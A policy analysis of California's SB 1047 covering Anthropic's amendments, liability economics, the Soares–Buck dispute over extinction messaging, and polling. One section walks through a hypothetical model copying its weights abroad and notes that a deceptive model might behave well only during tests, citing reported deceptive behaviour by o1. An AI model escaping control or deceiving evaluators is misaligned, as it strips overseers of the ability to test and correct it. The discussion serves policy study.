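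On 22 August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto because it considered the requirements premature and duplicative of federal work (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz still opposed the bill when the legislature passed it a week later, as Crouse (2024) reported in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. Elon Musk supported the bill on 26 August, calling it "a tough call", but this was hardly a change of position, since he had wanted AI regulation for more than 20 years.

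Many of these opponents objected to things Wiener could not have changed without abandoning the bill, such as its being a state law rather than a federal one. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI's four-page letter did not name a single provision the company wanted changed. He blamed the opposition on a well-funded disinformation campaign by Andreessen Horowitz and others, and thought most of the people behind it would have fought any bill.

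Both explanations are probably partly true. The companies and investors with the most at stake were unlikely to accept any version of the bill that still had an effect. Startups, academics and members of Congress had less reason to be hostile from the beginning, and a cleaner draft in February might have kept some of them neutral. By August they had spent months hearing about perjury and kill switches, and many had already taken a public position. The amendments may have helped more inside the legislature. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that some of the amendments might make the bill more likely to pass, and the Assembly passed it two weeks later.

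## Can liability after a catastrophe replace enforcement before one?

Liability can replace much of the enforcement before harm when a developer could afford to pay for the disaster. It works badly for the largest disasters, because no company can pay more than it has, and those disasters were the reason many AI safety supporters wanted a law. They disagreed with Anthropic mainly over this point. In July 2024, the company asked the legislature to rely on lawsuits after a catastrophe and on little more than honesty rules before one. By November 2026, Amodei was asking for both liability and binding rules.

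### The case for deterrence

A developer that expects to pay for any catastrophe it causes has a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent one, and it knows much more about its own models than a state official does. If it finds that one of its tests misses something, it can fix the test within weeks, while a regulator would have to notice the problem, draft a new rule and invite comments on it.

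Anthropic described its version of the bill as mostly a way to clarify tort law, the law under which people sue for injuries. Each company's published safety and security protocol (SSP) would record what that company considered reasonable care. Courts could then compare the protocols, and the standard would rise as companies learned from one another.

Amodei later gave a better account of why he feared early rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay that drew on Anthropic's experience with its own Responsible Scaling Policy. When the company gave itself a fixed list of precautions for future models, he wrote, requirements that hardly mattered could easily take up 95 percent of the compliance work (an illustrative figure), while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. A legislature usually can't fix a bad law as quickly as a company can rewrite its own bad policy.

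In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works better than regulation when companies understand a risk better than regulators do, and that regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm or might never be sued for it. All of these conditions plausibly hold for frontier AI. Anthropic stressed that developers understand the risks better than regulators, while its critics stressed that developers could never pay for the harm from a catastrophe.

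### A $5 billion company and a $400 billion disaster

A participant in an online discussion of Anthropic's July letter gave the critics' argument in numbers. Let *p* be the probability that a developer's model causes a certain disaster in the coming year, *H* the harm in dollars, and *A* the assets the developer could use to pay for it. Then:

- expected harm = *p* × *H*
- expected liability = *p* × min(*H*, *A*)

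Here min(*H*, *A*) is the smaller of *H* and *A*. The formula assumes that a court always holds the developer fully responsible, which favors the case for deterrence.

The participant imagined a developer worth $5 billion. The table adds a probability of 1 percent.

| Harm (*H*) | Assets (*A*) | Expected harm | Expected liability | Share of the harm the developer would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
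| $1 billion | $5 billion | $10 million | $10 million | 100% |
| $400 billion | $5 billion | $4 billion | $50 million | 1.25% |

For the smaller disaster, the developer's interest matches everyone else's. But suppose a $200 million testing program would cut the probability of the larger one from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The program would reduce expected harm by $2 billion, far more than it costs, but would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $25 million. A developer that cared only about its liability would not pay for it.

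AI companies have grown since 2024, but a developer worth $1 trillion could still be unable to pay for a $400 billion disaster. Most of its value would be investors' estimate of future profits, and that estimate would collapse once the company's model had caused the disaster. Shareholders would lose their investment and generally owe nothing more.

Managers of real companies care about more than legal bills. They don't want to kill anyone or lose the business, and some would buy the testing program anyway. But a law also has to work on the least careful developer. Anthropic's plan left skeptical companies free to ignore catastrophic risk "at their own peril". A developer that believes *p* is close to zero will expect almost no liability, whatever its assets, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

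The participant who proposed the example acknowledged that developers would have time to learn from lawsuits if several $1 billion disasters happened months or years before a $400 billion one, but not if AI capabilities jumped so quickly that the first disaster was enormous. People who expected gradual progress therefore had more reason to accept Anthropic's approach than people who expected a sudden leap.

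If a model escaped human control and killed most people, or helped someone take over the government, nobody could collect damages because there would be no court to sue in. One can account for this in the formula by multiplying expected liability by *q*, the probability that a court could establish responsibility and make the developer pay. For human extinction *q* is zero, so expected liability is zero whatever the developer's assets. For an engineered virus *q* might be well below one, because investigators would have to trace the virus to its maker and then show that a particular model had helped.

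### Insurance, near misses and injunctions

Compulsory insurance is the obvious fix. The $5 billion developer would need another $395 billion of cover, and at a 1 percent risk a fair premium would be about $3.95 billion a year. Better tests that halved the risk would cut the premium by nearly $2 billion, so the developer would now have a financial reason to spend $200 million on them.

An insurance requirement works only if insurers are willing to sell the policy. They normally set prices from records of past losses, and there are none for AI catastrophes. They would also need enough money to survive the claim, which is less likely the bigger the disaster. Congress faced this problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. It required nuclear operators to carry insurance but capped what they would owe, because insurers would not cover the worst accident.

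Compulsory insurance would also bring back much of what Anthropic wanted to avoid. The state would have to stop uninsured developers before they had harmed anyone, and insurers would demand their own tests and precautions. Insurers might choose better rules than officials, since they would lose money on bad ones, but developers would still be following somebody else's rules in advance. Amodei was open to this in his August 2024 letter.

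The law professor Gabriel Weil had another proposal, to award punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's losses) when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money. Weil also supported compulsory insurance, partly so that developers could pay these awards.

This works best when near misses are common. Suppose the same carelessness that creates a 1 percent chance of the $400 billion disaster also creates a 10 percent chance of a $100 million accident. To make the developer bear the full $4 billion of expected harm, a court would have to add about $40 billion in punitive damages to the smaller case, which is eight times what the developer has. The developer could afford the required award only if the smaller accident were about 80 percent likely. American courts would also resist,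 since the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages, and here they would be 400 times as large. A legislature could change some rules on punitive damages, but it could not change the constitutional limits or how much money the developer has.

Injunctions avoid the problem of limited assets because a court can stop a dangerous release whether or not the developer could pay for the damage. Anthropic's proposal still allowed enforcement before harm when a risk was imminent and catastrophic, so the company was not asking for liability alone.

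But the Attorney General must learn of the danger in time and prove it to a judge, and before release, most of the evidence is inside the company. This made the dispute over whistleblowers more important than it looked. Anthropic also wanted to protect them only when they reported false statements or breaches of the SSP. Under that limit, if a company was faithfully following a weak plan, an employee who thought a model was dangerous might have had the evidence the state needed for an injunction but no protection under the bill for handing it over.

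An injunction also comes too late once a developer has published a model's weights or thieves have copied them. Injunctions are therefore a good supplement to rules about testing and security, but they depend on those rules to reveal the danger.

### How AI safety supporters received the letters

One reader went through the July letter line by line on a forum popular with AI safety supporters. The reader accepted several of Anthropic's requests, including removing the uniform price rule, and had no strong objection to dropping the references to perjury. But the reader thought that ending the state's power to sue over inadequate SSPs would remove the bill's main way of preventing a catastrophe, while acknowledging that the state could also use this power to impose pointless costs.

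The reader was also unsure who would judge the quality of an SSP under Anthropic's plan. Courts were less likely than a small agency to come under the companies' influence, but they had no AI experts. The reader doubted that a developer could carry out its tests reliably if it could not describe them precisely without a lot of extra work.

One reader of Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047 thought they were not what one would expect from someone whose main goal was to prevent extinction, though the bill itself also seemed confused about that goal. In this reader's view, the amended bill would do less, both good and bad. The reader was unsure the original was better but would have taken a chance on it, including its Frontier Model Division.

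The harshest public criticism appeared in Vox, which accused Anthropic of trying to water down the bill. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, told Vox that delaying enforcement until after a catastrophe was "like banning the FDA from requiring clinical trials". The comparison reflects the worry about irreversible harm but makes SB 1047 sound stricter than it was. Drug companies need FDA approval to sell a new drug, but no version of the bill would have required developers to get state approval for a model.

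Tegmark also accused the company of a "cynical procedural move". He said its amendments touched on subjects handled by every committee in the legislature, which would give each committee another chance to kill the bill. In fact, only the Appropriations Committee still had to consider the bill, and it passed the amended text.

Safety supporters disagreed about the Vox article too. One defended Anthropic, saying the article ignored how often the company had made sacrifices for safety. Another thought Anthropic's policy work seemed bad. A third pointed out that SB 1047 might have helped Anthropic commercially, because the company was better prepared for it than its competitors. If so, self-interest alone does not explain the July letter very well.

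They also argued over the Frontier Model Division. On a charitable reading, Anthropic's position was that poor official guidance might be worse than letting companies with a strong interest in avoiding disaster decide for themselves. A critic replied that guidance would only add to companies' own precautions, since they would remain free to do more. The critic guessed that the division would be worth having even with only a 20 to 40 percent chance of giving good advice, but admitted to not having done the calculation. Amodei's point about wasted compliance work is the best answer, because engineers who spend time on useless requirements have less time for useful ones.

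Amodei's August letter got a warmer reception. One supporter of the bill called it thoughtful and considered Amodei's worry about overeager enforcement fair. But the same supporter wished Anthropic would endorse the bill and suspected that commercial interests partly explained why it didn't. Others noticed that the letter discussed misuse but not misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

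Anthropic's July letter had mentioned AI systems acting on their own in destructive ways, so the omission does not show that the company had stopped worrying about misalignment. But it matters to the argument about liability, because a disaster that leaves no working courts is more likely to come from a model that nobody controls than from misuse. The case for deterrence is weakest for that kind of disaster, since after most kinds of misuse there would still be courts, victims and a company to sue.

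One critic found it hard to see how Anthropic could expect catastrophic risks within one to three years and still oppose both a new agency and enforcement before harm occurred. A participant suggested that Anthropic might have expected to contain the danger in its own laboratory for a while, or might have thought that only the military and federal law enforcement could deal with a threat from careless competitors. Either belief would make a small California agency look less useful. The participant was not sure that either was right, and neither is a reason to think that lawsuits would work better.

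### Anthropic's proposals in 2026

In 2025, Anthropic supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety plans, including SB 53. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53's passage involved trading away liability provisions. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei said transparency had been the right approach while the risks were unclear, and that it was now time for binding rules.

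Amodei wanted independent testers to examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He compared this to how the United States regulates cars, airplanes and drugs. The comparison is surprisingly similar to Tegmark's remark about clinical trials two years earlier.

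The bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress was much more cautious. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) added that the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, and that no other agency could have suspended a model. These terms were close to the exception for imminent risks that Anthropic had proposed in July 2024.

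Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026. Hashim (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft let evaluators certify themselves, without a license or any official standards. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer labs the cheapest and least troublesome audit. The draft was also weaker on this point than Amodei's own June proposal, which would have had the government authorize and inspect private evaluators.

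Calvin, by then general counsel at Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". It required judges to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of failing to block it. This may matter less than Calvin feared, because a judge who had already found an imminent risk of mass casualties would be very unlikely to ignore it. His other objection was more serious. The draft would have stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so it could have made a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law.

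Hashim credited the draft with good rules on company security and with covering automated AI research and models that escape containment. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company had only turned its existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices that wanted to see it. He said the draft left out some ideas, such as Amodei's on slowing development, because they were too new. He conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

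That defense did not satisfy Mowshowitz (2026). In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he accepted that a draft bill need not contain everything its author wants. But he thought lawmakers would treat the text as a starting point for bargaining, and that Anthropic's terms were already too weak.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went much further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators working inside the labs, a speed limit on AI systems that build better AI systems, and a government power to hold back risky development. The last would let the government block dangerous training as well as dangerous releases. In 2024, Anthropic had not wanted the state to judge whether a company's ordinary tests were good enough.

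The speed limit would make a developer wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that Amodei wanted the law to require 60 to 90 days. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic had also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called a substantial delay when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This competition helps explain why he wanted a law, since a company that waits three months by itself could lose its lead, but it would lose less ground if its rivals had to wait too.

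Amodei now rejected relying on liability alone. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that "what we need is regulation *in addition to* existing product liability rules". He thought companies should still pay for harm they cause through carelessness, and that following the regulations should not protect them from lawsuits. He also wanted federal law to set a minimum that most state safety laws could exceed, which reversed the approach of the leaked draft. Mowshowitz agreed with him on both points.

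Some members of Congress were working on similar proposals. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a bill that combined a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers.

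Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a post on 7 December. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), he admitted that the company should not have presented the leaked text as something like a complete bill, and that the text's provisions on state law were too broad. He said Anthropic had always sought the strictest politically realistic rules, on SB 1047 and SB 53 as well as in Washington, and that both sides had criticized it for this.

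This adds a political reason to the one Amodei gave in June, that the evidence had changed. He pointed in particular to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how much damage frontier models could do to computer security. Both reasons fit Anthropic's July 2024 letter, in which the company called best practice unsettled and said it hoped its amendments would broaden support for the bill.

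But new evidence about cyberattacks mainly reduces the worry that the state would write rules for the wrong dangers. It has little bearing on whether a company could pay for damage that exceeds its assets, which was just as doubtful in 2024. One critic of the July letter had also warned that if a government waited two or three years to create a safety agency, it would need another two or three to make the agency work. In June 2026 Amodei worried that the first serious government measures were already at least a year behind the technology.

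## Was SB 1047 too weak to address the risk of extinction?

Anyone who expects AI to kill everyone unless governments stop its development would consider SB 1047 too weak. The bill might have made a careless lab less likely to lose control of a model, but it would not have stopped a careful lab from building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The bill's best-known supporters never claimed that it would. They disagreed with their more pessimistic allies about whether a modest law was worth having and whether its promoters should have talked openly about extinction.

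### MIRI, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Berkeley nonprofit founded in 2000. In a *Written statement* to a Senate forum, its chief executive, Bourgon (2023), said MIRI focuses on the technical problem of making smarter-than-human AI safe. Its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, expects such AI to cause human extinction.

A short item in MIRI's *September 2024 Newsletter* (2024) lists some of SB 1047's supporters and opponents and gives the bill about even odds of becoming law, but doesn't take a side. MIRI's own goal is clearer in its *October 2024 Newsletter* (2024), which discusses other researchers' plan to prevent smarter-than-human AI for 20 years. MIRI doubted the fixed period and preferred "halting until humanity is truly ready to proceed", and SB 1047 contained nothing like a halt.

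The same newsletter noted that Newsom, unlike most critics, had called the bill too weak. But he meant that it left out smaller models, while MIRI worries most about the most capable ones, so meeting his objection would have done little to address MIRI's concern.

The position of PauseAI, a grassroots group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, is less clear. Someone who wants a halt could still back a weaker law in the meantime, or could fear that it would make people complacent. In the 2025 discussion under the LessWrong post *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, one PauseAI volunteer urged readers to take up local organizing and lobbying but did not mention SB 1047.

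The Future of Life Institute campaigned for the bill but asked for it to be stronger. In a letter quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2024, it called the $500 million damage threshold "remarkably high" and very hard to assess in early testing. A lab might be able to show that its model can break into a power company's computers, but it could hardly predict whether the blackout would cost $400 million or $600 million. The institute wanted to drop the threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crime, and to count property damage as well as mass casualties from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

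It also said that big technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". It asked the legislature to either let the Frontier Model Division audit developers or require audits by certified outsiders. So at least one group with no known stake in Gray Swan had suggested mandatory outside audits before the legislature added them.

In public, the institute sounded much milder. In a full-page advertisement, it asked Newsom to "Protect the public. Protect innovation." (Future of Life Institute, 2024). In *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, its executive director, Aguirre (2024), said the bill had only tried to hold the largest companies to promises they had already made. Aguirre warned of cyberattacks, autonomous crimes and biological weapons, and called for further state, federal and global laws.

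The scientists held roughly the same position. Bengio and colleagues had called SB 1047 the bare minimum, and Bengio told the Senate it was "a major step toward" the rules he had recommended. Wiener himself said it would "not address all of AI's risks and harms".

### Soares's case for a blunter bill

Nate Soares, MIRI's president and co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought a modest first step might be worse than none. Some of his friends had helped draft SB 1047. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) recalled advising that the bill should be much more explicit about extinction and contain "regulations with teeth" to prevent it. He thought the first drafts had only "the faintest of teeth", which the legislature soon removed.

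He used SB 1047 as an example of a wider fault. In his view, many people who fear extinction talk to politicians about a milder danger, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon, because they think politicians will be more receptive to it.

He was right about how supporters promoted the bill. On the day of the Assembly vote, Senator Scott Wiener's office listed cyberattacks, weapons and "automated crime" as the dangers. A campaign page, *How to help pass crucial AI safety legislation*, told people writing to Newsom to keep their letters simple and leave out philosophical points. But an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the amended bill "a strong framework for effective oversight" of a loss of control that could end in human extinction. Legislators who read it would have known that some supporters feared extinction.

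Soares thought the milder message backfired because people notice when a remedy doesn't fit the danger. A politician might doubt that someone asking for annual reports really believed everyone was going to die, and look for another motive. The obvious one was that big companies wanted regulation to keep out competitors. Soares saw this happening when Senator Ted Cruz said regulation would put the United States behind China, and when J.D. Vance said it would entrench existing companies.

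These quotations are weak evidence. As Soares quotes them, both men were talking about regulation in general, not SB 1047. Neither had a vote on the bill, and both had reasons to dislike AI regulation no matter how its supporters described it.

In the comments, Soares judged SB 1047's effect on the public conversation to be "somewhere between neutral and quite bad". He thought people learned two false lessons from it: that nobody could mention extinction and be taken seriously, and that yearly safety reports would deal with the problem fairly well. He also thought the bill might have hardened Cruz and Vance, and Democrats such as Newsom and Pelosi, against regulation, though he was unsure how much of this it had caused.

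He recalled telling the drafters that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass, though he admitted that hindsight might have affected his memory. He had expected such a bill to improve the conversation, and to matter much more if it became law. His disagreement with his friends was therefore partly about the bill's purpose. They wanted a law, while he would have accepted a lower chance of one in return for a more honest argument about the danger.

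Another commenter thought the bill should have been stronger and clearer, but accepted that such a bill was not politically possible and concluded that no bill would have been better than what happened.

### Buck's replies

Soares's main opponent in the comments, who posts under the name Buck, thought that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack and that fewer people would have seen it as a step in the right direction. Buck asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger. The AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely would not have.

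Soares answered that he had wanted a different bill, one that named the threat of extinction and dealt with it directly, rather than the same bill with a few more restrictions. He did not say what duties this other bill would contain, so it is hard to judge. It would presumably have banned some kinds of training altogether, which would have given the companies that fought SB 1047 far more reason to fight it.

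Soares replied that because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a different bill with even a small chance of becoming law might have done better. That is true in hindsight, but the drafters had to choose before they knew about the veto. Buck had the better argument about which bill was more likely to pass, and Soares had already mostly conceded that point.

Buck and Soares also disagreed about what counts as speaking plainly. Buck said the people he knew who had worked on SB 1047 were happy to call it ridiculous that AI companies faced no real constraints on extreme risks. Soares found even this timid. He wrote that if a car is speeding toward a cliff, you shout "STOP" and don't suggest a conversation about "gravity risks".

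Soares's comparison assumes that the speaker thinks disaster is the likely outcome. One commenter, writing from the standpoint of someone who puts the risk at around 25 percent, could not honestly say that AI development should simply stop, because a badly designed halt might make things worse. Some of the caution that Soares took for cowardice probably reflected what people believed. He advised people to state their real views plainly, which is not a criticism of moderates who mean what they say.

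Buck's other reply was that politicians had become more open to these warnings almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares said congressional staff had been surprisingly receptive as early as the summer of 2023. He also described a dinner in late 2024 at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest warning they gave was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map" was a greater worry, and that this could start within three years.

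The official already held this view before anyone at the table had said it, so the story shows that the guests could safely have been blunter with this one person. It doesn't show that bluntness changes minds. Soares also granted that the mood had changed noticeably after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its models. He and Buck could both be largely right, since stronger models make a warning easier to believe, but somebody still has to give it.

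Buck thought SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, though it fell far short of everything he wanted from regulation. Soares had said much more about how people would interpret the bill than about what its clauses would do.

### Which clauses would have mattered if a model escaped?

Soares wrote that SB 1047 "more-or-less required AI companies to file annual safety reports". Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter, made it sound almost as modest in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, saying it mostly required companies to "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it". In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, a critic called the bill "sweeping" and listed liability, customer checks at data centers, a new auditing industry and broad protection for whistleblowers. That list is closer to the text than Soares's summary, but a bill with many provisions can still do little to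 reduce the risk of extinction.

Suppose a new model copies its own weights to a rented server abroad while a lab is testing it. The table shows how the bill's main clauses might have helped and when they would have stopped helping.

| Clause | What it might have done | When it would have stopped helping |
|---|---|---|
| Security measures before training | Made it harder for the weights to leave the lab | Once the weights had left |
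| Safety tests and outside audits | Revealed that the model tends to act on its own | If the model behaved well only during tests |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Kept a model that failed its tests away from the public | If the model escaped before release |
| Full shutdown | Stopped the copies that the lab controlled | For any copy outside the lab's control |
| Checks and shutdown powers at computing clusters | Interrupted an attempt to train a huge new model | If the copy used only enough computing power to run |
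| Report within 72 hours | Told the state about the escape | If the harm came first, or nobody could recapture the copy |
| Whistleblower protection | Let a worried employee warn the state earlier | If nobody noticed the danger, or the state did not act |
| Liability and fines | Gave the lab a reason to take care | If the disaster left nobody able to enforce them |

SB 1047 addressed loss of control more directly than Soares's summary suggests, though nearly all of its useful clauses would have worked only before a model escaped. Because its critical harms included crimes by a model acting on its own, a lab could not have planned only for human criminals. An early draft would also have required a lab's security to prevent "escape of the model weights."

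The testing clauses would have been only as good as the tests. MIRI's October newsletter reported that OpenAI had given outside testers its new o1 model only a week before release, and that one of them, Apollo Research, found that the model acted deceptively in some situations. A legal duty to test properly might have given testers more time. But a model that can deceive users might also deceive testers, so a good test result would have been less reassuring for the kind of model that worried Soares. A lab could have taken reasonable care by using the best available tests, even if those tests were not good enough.

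The legislature also removed the Senate version's ban on starting to train a model while an unreasonable risk remained. The Assembly privacy committee's summary of its amended bill mentions only a ban on using or releasing a dangerous model commercially or publicly. The change matters little for misuse by customers, who can't use a model before its release, but it matters a lot if a model might escape during training. Soares's complaint that the bill was weakened has some force on this point, though the lab would have judged the risk itself, and a lab whose managers did not believe in the risk of extinction would probably have started training anyway.

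SB 1047 did not limit how capable a model could become. A lab that took reasonable care could have kept building stronger models until it reached superintelligence. If nobody knows how to build a superintelligence safely, as Soares believes, reasonable care would mean not building one. In theory a court could have agreed, but the Attorney General would have had to prove this against a company's own experts, with no accepted test to rely on.

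The bill's value against extinction depended mostly on whether early models would make clumsy escape attempts that people could still contain. Incident reports and whistleblowers might then have given governments the evidence they needed for a stronger law. If people could not recover from the first serious escape, the bill would have done almost nothing once it began. A commenter on *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* similarly argued that the whistleblower rules would not fix everything but would help if the government also hired people able to act on a warning. The same commenter wished that supporters had written more about the bill's effect on AI risk and spent less time answering claims the commenter found ridiculous.

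### What would settle the argument about bluntness?

One of the bill's drafters thought a slightly weaker bill might have become law, while Soares thought the milder message had failed. Soares admitted that the veto could not settle their argument, since it was consistent with both explanations.

A few months after the exchange, Newsom signed the lighter SB 53. This gives some support to the drafter's view, although a lot else had changed since 2024. But SB 53's passage is mainly evidence about the effect of weaker duties, and a bill can combine weak duties with frank language, or strong duties with guarded language. It also doesn't show whether Soares was right to fear that a weak law leads people to underestimate the danger.

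Soares's best evidence for bluntness was the reception of his book, which does not soften its message. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The endorsements surprised the drafter of SB 1047, who started to doubt earlier assumptions about what people in Washington would accept but still wasn't sure that the bill should have been blunter. Soares acknowledged that an approach that worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

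The book is also a poor guide to legislation because most elected officials declined to comment on it, and none of the members of Congress who praised it in private had agreed to endorse it publicly. Legislators vote on bills in public, so private agreement isn't enough. The Future of Life Institute later got researchers, religious leaders, national security staff and actors to sign a statement against unsafe superintelligence. That is better evidence that people will take a blunt position publicly, but signing a statement is much less risky for a politician than voting for a law that powerful companies oppose.

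There is also some evidence that moderate language did little to protect SB 1047 from attack. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, accused Wiener of making developers plan for "machines run amok". After the veto, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, published by Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, complained of "science fiction narratives of dangerous AI superintelligence". Opponents mocked supporters over superintelligence even though supporters had mostly avoided talking about it. Still, the moderate bill passed the legislature, and nobody knows how many of the legislators who voted for it would have voted for one that warned of human extinction.

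A better test would be to randomly assign legislators to hear the same bill pitched as a response either to extinction risk or to cyberattacks and weapons, then record who agrees to support it. Keeping the bill's requirements identical would separate the effect of the language from the effect of a stricter law. To check Buck's claim about capabilities, advocates would have to repeat the test over several years and see whether legislators' opinions changed more after new models appeared or after people came to talk to them about the danger. Neither Soares nor Buck cited an experiment like this. Such an experiment would measure only how legislators respond to a pitch, while much of Soares's complaint was about what a weak bill leads people to believe years later.

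## Why did SB 1047 fail when polls favored it?

SB 1047 passed the legislature, but Newsom vetoed it. Most Californians liked the bill when a pollster described it to them, but probably few cared enough to hold a veto against him. The bill's opponents felt strongly about it, and several knew him well. Newsom's remarks suggest that he mainly wanted to protect an industry California depends on. He may also have wanted to please donors, but the evidence for that is circumstantial.

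### Supporters outside AI research

Many of the organizations that backed the bill had other worries about AI. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI* (2024) published letters to Newsom from three of them. SAG-AFTRA, a union of 160,000 performers, had seen people put its members into fake pornography and copy their likenesses without permission. The National Organization for Women had campaigned against such fakes, and its president saw SB 1047 as part of a broader effort to hold big technology companies accountable. Fund Her, which helps elect progressive women, did not want to repeat what happened with social media, whose harm to children had proved hard to reverse.

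SB 1047 would have done nothing about fake pornography. The groups wrote about catastrophes, and SAG-AFTRA's letter mentioned biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, but their members usually complained about other dangers.

Other unions joined them, including the service workers' SEIU, the food and commercial workers, the Iron Workers and the state's labor federation. Many of the federation's unions feared that AI would replace their members. Encode Justice, the youth group that co-sponsored the bill, said young people would have to live with any damage AI caused. On 24 September, more than 125 actors, directors and musicians told Newsom, "We voted for you", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024). One of them, Mark Ruffalo, had supported Newsom during the 2021 recall campaign.

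Elon Musk was the exception and backed the bill, even though he had called Wiener an "utter scumbag". Axios suggested that his motives might be mixed, since he had called for a six-month pause in AI development while continuing his own.

The coalition was broad, but it is harder to say how strongly its members felt. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the three co-sponsors reported that over 4,000 supporters had called the governor's office in September and over 7,000 had signed a petition. Those are modest numbers for a state of about 40 million people. The sponsors also counted "77% of California voters" as part of the coalition, a figure from their own poll.

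### What the polls asked

That poll, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), described the proposal without giving any argument against it. Respondents heard that companies would have to test their most powerful systems, add reasonable safeguards if the tests revealed catastrophic dangers, and answer to the Attorney General if they failed to do so.

Shortly before the Assembly vote in August, the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll with the opposite result. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported 46 percent against the bill and 28 percent for it. Before answering, respondents read arguments against the bill but none for it. They first read that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. They then read that SB 1047 would create an agency to decide how companies develop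 AI models, that small startups might owe tens of millions of dollars for not carrying out orders from "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state.

Wiener told The American Prospect that the Chamber's poll question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber replied that it had taken the wording from the bill's text on penalties. It had a point about the amounts, because 30 percent of a $100 million training run is $30 million, but a company that spends $100 million on computing power for one model is not a small startup. The bill also still contained the Frontier Model Division when the poll took place, but developers only had to consider the division's guidance.

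The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favors regulation, ran several polls of its own. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (July 2024) gave arguments from both sides, and 59 percent of respondents supported the bill. Critics still distrusted the wording, so AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote a new question with Dean Ball, the policy researcher who opposed the bill.

AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the poll's text, which listed the bill's main requirements and mentioned the new state board and the Attorney General's power to sue. According to the text, opponents feared that the bill would concentrate power in the AI industry and harm open-source AI, while supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons. In this poll, 62 percent of respondents supported the bill, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and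 independents, and 25 percent opposed it.

| Who commissioned or ran the poll | Dates in 2024 | Sample | Arguments in the question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 18–22 May | 800 likely voters | Supporters' only | 77% | Not given |
| AIPI | July | 1,000 respondents | Both sides' | 59% | 20% |
| California Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters | Opponents' only | 28% | 46% |
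| AIPI with Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters | Both sides' | 62% | 25% |

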